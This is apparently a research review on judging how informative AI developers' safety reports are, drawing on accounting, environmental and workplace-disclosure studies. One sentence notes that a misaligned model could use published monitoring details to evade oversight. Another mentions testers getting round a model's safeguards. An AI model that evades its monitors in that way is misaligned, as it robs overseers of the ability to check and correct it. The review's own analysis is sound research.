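Length is the number of words. Specificity is the share of the text made up of names, amounts, dates and other particulars. Researchers measure boilerplate as the share made up of phrases that recur in many other companies' reports, such as identical strings of four words. To measure repetition, they compare a company's report with its own from the year before. If the wording has hardly changed, the company has probably added little.

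Researchers can also measure how investors and analysts react to a report. If it contains news, share prices or trading volume should move more than usual when it comes out, and analysts may revise their forecasts. This test is closest to the definition of informativeness because it captures whether somebody's beliefs changed. But it suits AI safety badly, since a developer may have no listed shares. A system card also usually appears on the same day as the model, so any price movement may be a response to the product. And investors care about harm to the company, which may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else.

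### One test reported in two ways

An invented example shows how these measures work in practice. A developer has tested a model's ability to troubleshoot virology experiments, and writes:

> We take biological risk seriously and tested the model extensively before release. Working with leading experts, we ran a rigorous evaluation of its knowledge of laboratory work. The model did not show a meaningful increase in risk, and our robust safeguards further reduce the potential for misuse. We will continue to monitor this area closely.

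The developer could have reported the same test like this:

> We gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions on fixing failed virology experiments. Without safeguards, using web search and the best of four prompts, it answered 58% correctly (95% confidence interval: 51% to 65%). Twelve virologists averaged 45%. We had said before testing that only a score below 45% would rule out expert-level help, so we cannot rule it out. With safeguards on, the model refused 182 questions, but an outside tester we paid got answers to 30 of them in two days. Testing ended on March 3, nine days before release. Our own staff had used the model without safeguards since January 20.

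The table shows both passages' scores on the eight items, with one point for a full answer and half a point for one with an important gap.

| Item | Vague passage | Detailed passage |
|---|---|---|
| Specific result | 0: no score | 1: score and confidence interval |
| Method and elicitation | 0: only "rigorous" | 0.5: format, tools and prompts, but no sample question |
| Baseline or threshold | 0: none | 1: experts' average and a threshold set in advance |
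| Before and after safeguards | 0: no results for either | 1: both |
| Unfavorable findings | 0: none | 1: high score, and a way around the safeguards |
| Independence | 0: unnamed experts, unclear role | 0.5: a paid outsider, unnamed, who tested only the safeguards |
| Timing | 0.5: "before release" | 1: dates |
| Internal use | 0: not mentioned | 0.5: start date, but not the purpose |
| Total | 0.5 | 6.5 |

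The equal weights are arbitrary, and a reader worried about theft of the model would care most about the result without safeguards. But no sensible weighting would reverse the order. The detailed passage also lets a reader work out that staff had used the model without safeguards for six weeks before testing ended, which the developer did not say outright. The passage's higher score does not mean the model is safer, and anyone who read both passages would be more worried after the detailed one.

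Now suppose the developer doubles the vague passage from 55 words to 110 by adding this:

> Safety is central to our mission. Our dedicated teams followed industry-leading practices throughout, and we consulted a wide range of stakeholders. We also considered many ways in which people might misuse the model. While no test is perfect, we are confident in our comprehensive approach and remain committed to transparency, responsible innovation and continuous improvement.

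The score is still 0.5. By length alone, however, the vague passage now beats the detailed one, which has 104 words.

The other text measures work better. The detailed passage contains 15 figures and dates, and the vague one contains none at either length. Nearly all of the vague passage would fit any developer's card, so its boilerplate share would be high. Repetition is less reliable. If the developer reused the detailed passage for its next model and changed every figure, more than 80% of the words would stay the same even though all the results were new. Specificity is also easy to inflate. "Our 312 staff in 14 offices take biological risk seriously" adds two figures but no information about the risk.

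### Writing for the checklist

Once a checklist is public, developers can write their reports to suit it. Some of this is harmless, since a company that adds a human baseline only to gain a point has still published the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by asking for concrete facts. They ask about the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the designers developed the test. A developer could answer that broader question with pleasant generalities, but to answer the specific ones it has to state the facts, admit a shortcoming or lie.

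A developer that wanted to mislead readers would do better to report its tests selectively. It could run ten, report the five most reassuring in full detail, and earn a good STREAM score for each. STREAM would not reveal the other five. Registering the tests and their thresholds with an outsider beforehand would make this harder. But STREAM checks only whether the developer registered in advance how it would interpret the results, and a developer that admits it did not can still earn full credit. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors with access to private information choose their own measures. They recognize that audits can also become a checkbox exercise and that companies may shop around for friendly auditors. Many of them work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the proposal, but it does address the choice of tests, which a checklist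 applied to a finished report cannot.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. It found that scores on many of the benchmarks rise with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing, even in a report with accurate numbers and a full description of the method. The paper recommends measuring safety in ways that researchers can separate statistically from general capability. Until developers use such measures, a reader should ask whether any model of similar ability would have got the same score.

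### Details that are dangerous to publish

Some details a skeptical reader would want, such as exactly how the testers got past the safeguards, would also help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use published details of a company's monitoring to evade it.

STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The developer can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least disclose whether a model crossed a threshold, and give the full results to a government institute, which would write a public summary.

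Under these arrangements, the public has to rely on the outside body's competence and independence, which evaluation reports have seldom documented. The arrangements are still better than disclosing nothing, but developers should rarely need them, because an attacker gains almost nothing from details such as a confidence interval or the average score of a group of virologists. In the 2025 reports, Google published confidence intervals for the virology test but not the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. As with the White House commitments, at least one competitor had published what each company left out.

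## Financial reporting: analysts, shareholders and regulators' letters

Accounting researchers can use natural experiments to study outside scrutiny. For example, when two stockbrokers merge, the companies both followed tend to lose an analyst. Studies of such events come closer than any study of AI developers to isolating the effect of outside demand on disclosure, although one popular design proved much weaker than it first appeared.

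### When a company loses an analyst

Securities analysts study listed companies, forecast their earnings and question their managers. It is hard to measure analysts' effect by comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few, because analysts may prefer companies that already report well. *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure* (Irani and Oesch, 2013) avoids this problem with a design that Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk introduced, which uses mergers between brokers. If both brokers have an analyst on the same company, the merged firm often lets one of the two go, for reasons unrelated to that company's reporting.

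Irani and Oesch used 13 mergers between American brokers from 1994 to 2005. In the first, Paine Webber, with 52 analysts, took over Kidder Peabody, with 57. Both firms covered 257 of the same stocks, and the combined firm kept only 53 of the 109 analysts. Across all 13 mergers, Irani and Oesch had usable accounts for 1,179 companies that both merging brokers had covered. They measured how these companies' reporting changed between the last financial year before the merger and the first full year after it, then subtracted the change at all other companies over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected all companies alike, such as a new accounting rule.

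The affected companies lost 1.1 analysts on average, relative to the rest. They had started with about 24, so the shock was small.

Irani and Oesch judged reporting quality mainly by accruals, the adjustments that separate a company's profit from its cash flow, such as sales it has booked but not yet been paid for. Managers have some discretion over accruals and can use it to make results look better. The researchers estimated a normal level for each company from its industry, sales growth and equipment, then measured how far actual accruals were above or below that level, as a share of total assets. The larger the difference, the harder it is for investors to tell how the business is doing.

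After the mergers, the gap widened by 3.0 percentage points relative to other companies, or by 2.5 points once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. The gap had averaged 11.9% of assets before, so it grew by a fifth to a quarter, a surprisingly large response to the loss of about one analyst in 24.

The result survives several checks. When Irani and Oesch tested false merger dates a year earlier or a year later, the effect vanished. Companies that only one of the two brokers had covered had no meaningful loss of analysts, and their reporting did not change. When the period after the merger was extended to three years, the effect was still 1.8 points. In an ordinary regression on the same kind of data, however, more analysts were associated with slightly worse reporting, which would have wrongly suggested that analysts do no good. Simple comparisons between AI developers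 that face more and less scrutiny could mislead in the same way.

The paper's account of which companies responded is less well supported than its estimate of the average effect. Irani and Oesch conclude that reporting deteriorated only where managers were well protected from shareholders and takeovers. The gap widened by 4.3 points at companies with many such protections and by 1.7 points at the others, and only the first figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. But a rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that the two figures are not statistically distinguishable from each other. They also report a stronger effect at companies that had few analysts to begin with. In the February 2013 draft, however, the estimates for those companies match the simplest full-sample estimates to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error.

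Irani and Oesch also looked at the text of annual reports. After a company lost an analyst, its report grew by about 2,500 words, from an average of about 37,000, and became slightly harder to read. The increase in length is only weakly significant, and the researchers assume that longer reports are worse. If they are right, less scrutiny led companies to publish longer but less useful reports.

Scrutiny by analysts also has a drawback. In a follow-up using the same kind of mergers, *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management*, Irani and Oesch (2014) distinguished manipulation of accruals from "real" earnings management, in which managers change the business itself to improve short-term figures, for example by cutting research spending. Companies that lost an analyst manipulated accruals more and used real earnings management less. Scrutiny by analysts had apparently led managers to replace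 some manipulation of the accounts with business decisions that are harder for outsiders to question. An AI developer under pressure over its published scores could respond similarly, by training the model toward the tests.

### Why companies also volunteered more

Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2014), in *Shaping Liquidity*, studied the same kind of shock and found what looks like the opposite. Companies that lost outside coverage voluntarily gave more timely and more informative earnings guidance, which is management's public forecast of profits. They seem to have done this to narrow the gap in knowledge between institutions and small investors, and the extra guidance made their shares easier to trade.

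The two findings are compatible because analysts both supply investors with information and monitor managers. When an analyst leaves, investors have fewer forecasts, so a manager who cares about the market for the company's shares has a reason to publish more. But the manager also has one fewer expert checking the accounts. A company could therefore publish an extra forecast and then use its accruals to make sure it meets that forecast.

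A company's response may also depend on its need for capital. Irani and Oesch split their sample by sales growth, reasoning that growing companies are more likely to need investors' money soon. The accrual gap widened by 4.2 points at slow-growing companies and by 1.1 points at fast-growing ones, and the second figure could easily be chance. They found a similar but smaller contrast between companies that had recently issued shares and those that had not. The estimates show only that reporting did not clearly get worse at companies in need of capital after they lost an analyst, although the paper's conclusion suggests that it improved.

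Balakrishnan and colleagues' result fits Kartik and colleagues' prediction that a firm will say less when disclosure is costly and it expects an outsider to inform the audience anyway. If evaluators affect AI developers as analysts affect listed companies, they would make developers' own reports more accurate but lead developers to volunteer less. A researcher who counted documents or pages would see the drop in disclosure but miss the gain in accuracy.

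### Index funds and the thousandth company

Shareholders may have more influence than analysts because they own the company. Their effect on disclosure is hard to isolate, since large funds may prefer companies that already disclose a lot. Several researchers therefore used the Russell indexes, two lists of American shares that many funds copy or use as a benchmark.

Until 2007, the index provider Russell ranked companies by market value on the last trading day of May. It put the largest 1,000 in the Russell 1000 and the next 2,000 in the Russell 2000. The companies ranked 1,000th and 1,001st were almost the same size, and neither could control its exact rank. But Russell weighted each company by its share of its own index, so the lower-ranked company's weight was ten to fifteen times larger, according to *Do Institutional Investors Demand Public Disclosure?* (Karolyi and Bird, 2016).

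Some invented round numbers show why. Suppose that the companies in the Russell 1000 are worth $12 trillion, those in the Russell 2000 are worth $1 trillion, and the companies just above and below the cutoff are each worth $1.5 billion. The one in the Russell 1000 makes up 0.0125% of its index, so a $1 billion fund that copies the index holds $125,000 of its stock. The one in the Russell 2000 makes up 0.15% of its index, so a fund of the same size holds $1.5 million. A company that slips from rank 1,000 to rank 1,001 should therefore gain institutional owners, unless far more money follows the Russell 1000 than the Russell 2000.

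Boone and White (2015), in *The effect of institutional ownership on firm transparency and information production*, compared companies close to the cutoff between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 stock indexes. Those at the top of the Russell 2000 had more institutional ownership than those at the bottom of the Russell 1000. Their managers also disclosed more information, more analysts followed them, and their shares were easier to trade.

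The journal version of Bird and Karolyi's study covers every 8-K filing between 1996 and 2006. An 8-K is the form American companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. Bird and Karolyi estimate that institutional ownership increased by 9.8% at companies at the top of the Russell 2000 compared with those at the bottom of the Russell 1000. The Russell 2000 companies' 8-Ks were 4.7% longer and contained 21.3% more graphics. These companies also filed more often and covered more items in each filing.

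Bird and Karolyi then tested whether investors learned anything from the additional material. Share prices moved more, up or down, when these companies filed, and the increase was related to the added length, graphics and exhibits. Bird and Karolyi therefore treat longer filings as better disclosure, while Irani and Oesch treat them as worse. Bird and Karolyi's interpretation is better supported because they checked it against how investors reacted. Annual reports and event announcements may also differ, since companies have more room to pad annual reports.

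Funds that copy an index seldom trade on an announcement, so the investors who used the information were probably not the ones whose arrival prompted companies to disclose it. This would be an encouraging precedent for AI, where a bank or government department might get a developer to publish information that other people need more. But the precedent holds only if crossing the line changes who owns the company.

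Wei and Young's *Selection Bias or Treatment Effect?* gives good reasons to doubt that claim. Russell does not release its May ranking to researchers, so Boone and White, like many others, worked out the order from the weights published in June. Russell sets those weights after it has assigned each company to an index, and they count only the shares that the public can buy. A company in which a family holds a large stake can therefore rank at the bottom of the Russell 1000 in June even if its total value is well above the cut-off. Such a company would tend to have fewer institutional owners whichever index it was in.

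Wei and Young reproduced Boone and White's gap in institutional ownership almost exactly, but they found nearly the same gap in March, before the annual index reshuffle. Between March and September, ownership did not change significantly more on one side of the index cutoff than on the other. Companies just inside the Russell 1000 were also worth $726 million more than those just outside it. When Wei and Young rebuilt the May ranking from public share prices and used it to predict which index each company would join, they found no significant jump in institutional ownership.

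Ian Appel and colleagues have objected to the March comparison because most companies stay in the same index from one year to the next. If membership attracts institutional owners, some of the gap should already exist in March. The objection is fair for the March figures, but it doesn't explain the difference in size or why the jump disappears with the May ranking.

Boone and White's finding is therefore best read as describing two groups of companies that already differed. It is less clear whether Bird and Karolyi's finding has the same problem. They describe their design in terms of values at the end of May, and Wei and Young criticize a later paper of theirs, on tax. But if ownership does not jump at the May cut-off, the 9.8% increase their argument depends on is in doubt, and the longer filings need another explanation. The journal also printed a corrigendum to Bird and Karolyi's disclosure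 paper in January 2020. The present evidence that shareholders cause companies to disclose more is much weaker than the evidence that analysts do.

### Letters from the regulator

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review companies' filings and send a company a comment letter when something seems unclear or missing. The company must reply, often by amending the filing or agreeing to change the next one, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence. Like a critic's complaint about a system card, a comment letter identifies a particular omission in a particular document, but companies cannot safely ignore the SEC's letters.

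Zahn Bozanic, Richard Dietrich and Bret Johnson reported in 2017 that companies changed their disclosures after receiving letters from regulators. *The Role of External Regulators in Mergers and Acquisitions* examines letters about takeovers of listed companies and finds that the resulting amendments contained new information relevant to the value of the deal. Takeovers that drew a letter were more likely to be completed and to have their price revised, though they also took longer. A revised price is strong evidence that a disclosure was informative, because it means somebody changed a decision worth a great deal of money.

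These studies are limited because the SEC does not pick companies at random. A company with a poor filing is more likely to get a letter and may also have been more likely to fix the filing without one. The correspondence reduces this doubt somewhat, since anyone can compare what the SEC staff asked for with what the company then added.

In a 2018 study, Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Tucker found that companies that had received no letter revised the business risks section of their annual reports more when the SEC had questioned the same section in the report of an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. Some of this could reflect a problem that the whole industry faced at the time, which would have prompted both the letters and the revisions. If the letters did influence companies that hadn't received one, those companies are poor controls for the ones that had,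 just as rival AI developers are poor controls for one another.

Demand from regulators can also produce a lot of padding. In a 2017 study of American annual reports since the mid-1990s, Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found that the reports had become longer, more repetitive and less specific, with more boilerplate. They traced most of the added length to new requirements from the SEC and the accounting standard-setter. The study tracks a trend without a comparison group of exempt companies, so it can't show what reports would have looked like without the rules. Still, it is plausible that general rules produce more padding than comment letters do. In a comment letter, the regulator asks one company about one gap, and may write again if the reply is vague. When a rule requires every company to cover a topic, a lawyer can comply with wording that would suit any of them. AI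 developers could respond in the same way to SB 53's requirement for summaries of catastrophic risk.

### What AI developers do not face

Analysts, shareholders and the SEC work with listed companies' annual accounts, which independent auditors check against common rules. The common rules let Irani and Oesch compute the same measure for every company, and the audit limits how far a manager can exaggerate the figures. AI has no equivalent system. Developers choose their own tests and report most of the results without any outside check, so pressure might lead them to publish more without making any of it more accurate.

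Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, and the SEC can also bring a case. Liability for false safety claims is much more limited. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are listed and must not mislead their shareholders, but shareholders would be suing over losses on their shares. People harmed by a model would need another basis to sue.

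A listed company's share price can react to an announcement within minutes, so managers quickly learn what investors think of a disclosure. A company that will soon need to sell shares has a strong reason to keep investors' trust. AI developers also need enormous amounts of capital, but a private developer can answer its investors' questions in a closed meeting.

The shortage of comparable firms matters more to researchers than to the developers. In the two smallest mergers Irani and Oesch studied, the brokers had only seven and eight stocks in common, about as many as there are leading AI developers. The estimated effect on the accrual gap was an increase of 26.4 percentage points in one merger and a decrease of 16.4 points in the other, compared with an average increase of about 3 points across all 13 mergers. Neither extreme means anything by itself, and a researcher who had seen only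 one of those two mergers could have drawn almost any conclusion.

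## Environmental and workplace reporting: activists, press releases, auditors and buyers

Accounting research deals mostly with information that investors want. Reports on pollution, climate risk and workplace safety, like those on AI safety, also matter to people who don't own shares in the company. Researchers who study how companies respond to campaigners, reporters, auditors and customers on these subjects have found stronger evidence that outside pressure changes what companies do than that it changes what they publish.

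### Which polluters report selectively

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) report in *Environmental disclosure* that by 2016 nearly all of the 100 largest companies in Japan, France and the United Kingdom issued sustainability reports. The article summarizes their study *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), which examined whether the published figures gave a fair picture of the damage a company did. The study covers 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007.

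Marquis and Toffel describe their method in an earlier draft, whose figures may differ slightly from the published ones. The research firm Trucost worked out which pollutants and natural resources were relevant to each company and put a price on the damage from each. Marquis and Toffel then calculated the share of these items for which the company had published a worldwide figure, and the share of the company's total damage that the published items caused. They subtracted the second share from the first, so a positive score means that the company had mainly published figures for its less harmful items.

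In the draft's example, a railroad publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants, or 81%, but those 22 cause only 51% of its damage. The railroad therefore looks more open than it is, and its score is 0.30, the difference between the two shares. The table compares it with three other companies. The cement producer's figures are invented.

| Company | Share of items published | Share of damage published | Selective disclosure |
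|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad that leaves out five pollutants | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Cement producer that publishes only its greenhouse gases | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.85 |
| Company that publishes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Company that publishes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse had a selective-disclosure score about 0.10 lower, nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to scrutiny, since campaigners watch heavy polluters most closely and these companies have more to fear from getting caught. The result fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that firms with poor reputations will respond to pressure by disclosing their failures as well as their successes.

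The evidence on whether campaigners reduce selective disclosure is mixed. Selective disclosure was no lower overall in countries with more environmental groups per head or stronger civil liberties, but the gap in selective disclosure between heavy polluters and cleaner companies was larger there. If environmental groups made heavy polluters less selective without changing the average, cleaner companies must have been slightly more selective where there were more groups. Critics may mostly affect the companies they are likely to target.

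Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange, where they often face stricter reporting rules, averaged −0.106, against −0.051 for other companies. Marquis and Toffel say the second group engaged in selective disclosure nearly twice as much. But both averages are negative, so companies in both groups tended to publish their more harmful figures, unlike the railroad.

The cement producer has hidden 19 of its 20 figures, yet it scores far better than a company that publishes everything. This is a weakness in the measure, because any company whose damage comes mostly from one well-known pollutant can score well by publishing that one number, and many heavy polluters are in this position. Marquis and Toffel allow for differences between broad industries, which removes some of the problem but probably not all of it, so some of the apparent effect of scrutiny may come from how the score is calculated.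 They also acknowledge that companies may omit important figures through inattention rather than to mislead anyone.

The same idea would be useful for system cards, because it would distinguish a developer that reports ten minor risks from one that reports the two serious ones. But it would be hard to decide how much weight to give each risk. Trucost could use academic estimates of what pollution costs society, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. Nobody has comparable figures for the risks of an AI model, and developers and their critics would disagree about them.

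### Shareholder proposals about climate risk

Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, such as a request for a report on climate risk. Other shareholders usually vote them down. In *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) investigated whether companies that receive such proposals disclose more anyway.

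The study used data from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, a London nonprofit that sends companies a climate questionnaire every year. The sample covers 265 S&P 500 companies from 2010 to 2016. CDP asked about risks from climate regulation, physical risks such as flooding, and other risks such as changes in what consumers want. A company scored one point for each kind of risk it disclosed, and the average was 2.2 out of 3.

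Flammer and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, after removing the trend common to all companies. In the year after an environmental proposal, a company's disclosure score was about 0.10 points higher, an increase of 4.6%. That is about one more kind of risk disclosed for every ten proposals.

Shareholders may have targeted companies that were about to disclose more anyway, so Flammer and colleagues looked at "waves", in which one shareholder sends the same proposal to at least five companies in the same season. Such a shareholder is probably pursuing its own agenda rather than reacting to any one company's plans. The estimate based on waves is 0.35 points per proposal, more than three times as large, though less precise. It relies on the assumption that a wave affects disclosure only through the proposals. An investor who runs a campaign may also talk to managers in private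 or to the press, in which case the estimate attributes the effect of the whole campaign to the proposals.

According to the paper's abstract, proposals work especially well when they come from institutional investors, and even better when those investors hold shares for the long term. The paper's tests give little support for this. The effect was 0.118 for institutions and 0.062 for other shareholders, but that difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.50). So could the difference between long-term and short-term institutions (p = 0.33).

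The score measures only the volume of disclosure, since a vague answer about flooding earns the same point as a detailed one. Share prices give some indication of whether investors learned anything. In 248 cases where a company disclosed climate risks after an environmental proposal, its shares gained about 1% over the 21 trading days around the disclosure, after adjusting for market movements. Over 11 days, the gain was about 0.5% and only marginally significant.

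Flammer and colleagues also mention that in May 2017, ExxonMobil fought a shareholder proposal that it disclose how climate change could hurt its business. The proposal was not binding, but 63% of shareholders supported it, and Exxon later agreed to disclose the information. This is close to the strongest evidence a single company could provide. The shareholders had asked for specific missing information and Exxon had publicly opposed providing it, so it is hard to argue that the company was planning to disclose it all along.

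But a vote like that is rare. Flammer argues in an article for the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, that a legal requirement would probably raise the quantity and quality of disclosure more than shareholder activism would. She suggests that long-term investors pursue both.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence on publicity comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009 its headquarters told the regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 (in seven regions) or $45,000 (in the other three). The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and the trade press.

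Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty has probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first gets a press release. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so companies had little opportunity to keep their penalties just below it. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near those penalized just above the cutoff with what happened at other workplaces near those penalized just below it.

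Johnson's 2017 draft gives an example of how quickly a penalty could reach the local news. OSHA inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in January 2009 and imposed penalties of $73,275 on April 16. Its regional office, which already had a $40,000 cutoff for press releases, issued one at once, and *The Gainesville Times* ran the story the same day. The release suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture and listed faults such as missing guardrails.

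After a press release about a workplace's penalty, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers, a drop of 1.7 violations. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. News of a nearby workplace's penalty therefore seems to have reduced violations more than a workplace's own inspection did.

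Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His 2017 draft reported the same 73% reduction but put the number of inspections at 40 or more. The 73% figure is safer to quote because the conversion into inspections depends heavily on assumptions.

Violations come to light only when OSHA inspects a workplace, so the comparison could mislead if press releases also changed which workplaces it inspected. Johnson sets out this problem formally in an online appendix. The injury results help with it because an employer would find it harder to hide a death or several hospital admissions than a missing guardrail. In the draft, there were fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents at nearby workplaces after a press release.

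The improvement occurred only where unions were strong. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in the county who belonged to unions, and by whether the state had a right-to-work law, which tends to weaken unions. The most likely reason, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage and unions help them use it. Most people who read that an AI model has launched without a system card have no comparable way to put pressure on the developer.

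Johnson's study measures companies' conduct after OSHA published information about them. He did not examine whether the companies published anything more themselves. Government inspectors had found the violations, so the companies largely could not avoid bad publicity by saying less. An AI developer can often avoid it by making its reports less frank.

### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

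Companies often choose and pay the auditors who check them. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client, and an AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to have their emissions audited. To reward accurate reporting, the reform stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

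Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Such a report is weak evidence that a plant complies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of plants exceed the limit, and that auditors pass every clean plant and 80% of the dirty ones. A pass would then lower the estimated chance that a plant exceeds the limit from 60% to only 55%. If auditors passed just 20% of the dirty plants, a certificate that might have exactly the same wording would lower the estimate to 23%.

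Duflo and colleagues found that, under the reform, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as complying with the standards. Because the researchers assigned the reform at random, the plants' plans and characteristics cannot easily explain the difference. The trial is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of polluters' reports or shareholder proposals. It also concerns the accuracy of reports, which those studies could measure only indirectly.

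The plants in the reformed system also reduced their pollution. This may not happen with AI, because the plants faced legal limits on emissions and a regulator that received the audits, so a plant that could no longer count on a false report had good reason to clean up. An AI developer can often legally release a model that did poorly on a safety test. The finding on accuracy should apply better to AI, but it depends on somebody being able to check the auditor's results, as a second inspector can by measuring the smoke from the same chimney. Checking is harder with AI because two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model.

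The trial also did not test whether anyone can persuade companies to accept auditors they have not chosen, because the plants had to submit to audits. A voluntary scheme might attract mainly the companies that expect to do well.

### Climate questionnaires from customers

Buyers have also tried to get environmental information from their suppliers. Walmart did so on its own in 2008, but separate requests are expensive for the buyer, and a supplier may receive several different questionnaires. CDP started its supply chain program in 2007 to solve this problem. Buyers pay to join and give CDP a list of their suppliers each year. CDP then sends those suppliers a standard questionnaire on the buyers' behalf, though suppliers are free to ignore it.

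Much of the resulting information stays private, according to Deng's unpublished working paper, *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains* (2025). Suppliers can choose whether to make their answers to the questionnaire's general climate section public. A second section asks them to divide their emissions among their customers and report them product by product. Only the customers who asked can read that section, and some answers go to a single customer. CDP does not verify or audit any of the answers.

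Jira and Toffel (2013), in *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change*, used the program's data on thousands of suppliers in 49 countries to study which ones respond. Suppliers were more likely to share information when requests from buyers were more common and when the buyers seemed committed to using the answers. Suppliers in more profitable industries or in countries that regulated greenhouse gases were also more likely to share information.

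Jira and Toffel found evidence that the same factors affected how complete the answers were and whether suppliers were willing to make them public. If the pattern holds for AI, a government department should get a fuller answer from a developer when other customers ask the same question and when the contract visibly depends on the reply. But these are associations, and suppliers that receive many requests probably have more large customers and may have more staff to fill in forms. The finding on regulation also suggests that some suppliers already had the figures because of the law, so answering took little extra work.

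CDP reports that 19 buyers in the program asked 2,318 suppliers for information in 2008, and 634 replied. In 2019, 125 buyers sent more than 13,000 requests, and almost 7,000 companies replied. The response rate on climate rose from 27% to 53%, which CDP presents as a fundamental change in how suppliers behave.

CDP can't show that its requests caused the rise, because it has no comparison group of similar suppliers that weren't asked. Between 2008 and 2019, governments signed the Paris Agreement and investors became more interested in climate risk, so many of these companies might have started measuring their emissions anyway. The group of suppliers also changed as new buyers joined. If the new buyers' suppliers were already used to reporting, the response rate would have risen even if no supplier had changed its behavior. Changes in the group could also have lowered the rate, because buyers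 such as Stanley Black & Decker extended their requests to over 1,000 suppliers, many of which had presumably never reported before.

Another difference is that the 2008 figure is a number of suppliers, while the 2019 figure is a number of requests. A supplier with several participating customers can receive more than one request. If the 13,000 requests went to 10,000 companies, for example, about 70% of those companies replied. Neither rate measures the quality of the answers. CDP sells memberships to buyers, so it has an interest in showing that the program works.

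Some of CDP's other evidence is more persuasive. In 2018, 40 companies in China disclosed environmental data to investors through CDP, and 400 disclosed it to customers. The gap partly reflects how many companies each group asked, but it supports CDP's argument that customers can reach private and little-known companies that have no shareholders or brand to worry about. CDP also recalls that a company with around 400 employees, when asked about its greenhouse gas emissions, replied that it did not own any greenhouses. The company had never measured its emissions, so it had no bad result to hide. A customer's request can lead a company like this to produce new information. An economic model of firms deciding whether to reveal what they already know would leave out this effect.

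Deng compared suppliers' emissions in the five years before their first customer joined the program with those in the five years starting when that customer joined, and measured the change against similar suppliers with no participating customers. Direct emissions fell by 8% relative to one comparison group and 6.9% relative to another. The reduction was larger where suppliers had less bargaining power, as one would expect if pressure from customers caused it.

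The estimate is fragile, however. The effect was no longer statistically significant with a window of only three years on either side, which Deng takes as a sign that customers' influence takes time. CDP does not release the full list of suppliers that received requests, so Deng assumes that each buyer asked its 100 most important ones. A buyer that joins the program has probably also begun to act on climate change in other ways, such as changing what it orders or what its contracts require, and the estimate cannot easily separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the questionnaire.

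The emissions data have a further problem. They come from Trucost, which uses a company's published figures where they exist and estimates the rest. If a supplier starts to publish its emissions because a customer asked, Trucost can replace its estimate with the supplier's unaudited figure. Emissions would then appear to fall whenever that figure was lower than the estimate, even if the supplier had changed only what it disclosed.

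Deng's study, like Johnson's, is mainly about conduct. A 2024 working paper by Bonetti and colleagues studies disclosure itself and, according to Deng, finds that emissions disclosure spreads from customers to their suppliers through CDP. That is closer to the question about AI, where a bank or a government department might ask a developer for unpublished test results.

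## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

Since October 2023, AI developers have faced something like CDP's questionnaire. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score them on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. One stated aim of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was to encourage developers to share more, so its three rounds test whether scoring developers leads them to disclose more. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the list of companies changed each time, and most of the questions changed in 2025.

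### How the scoring works

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. "Upstream" indicators cover what went into a model, such as data, labor and computing power. "Model" indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and "downstream" indicators cover its distribution and use. The researchers score each company on a single flagship model.

In the first round, the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had published. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 85.2% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent the companies their scores and gave them two weeks to object.

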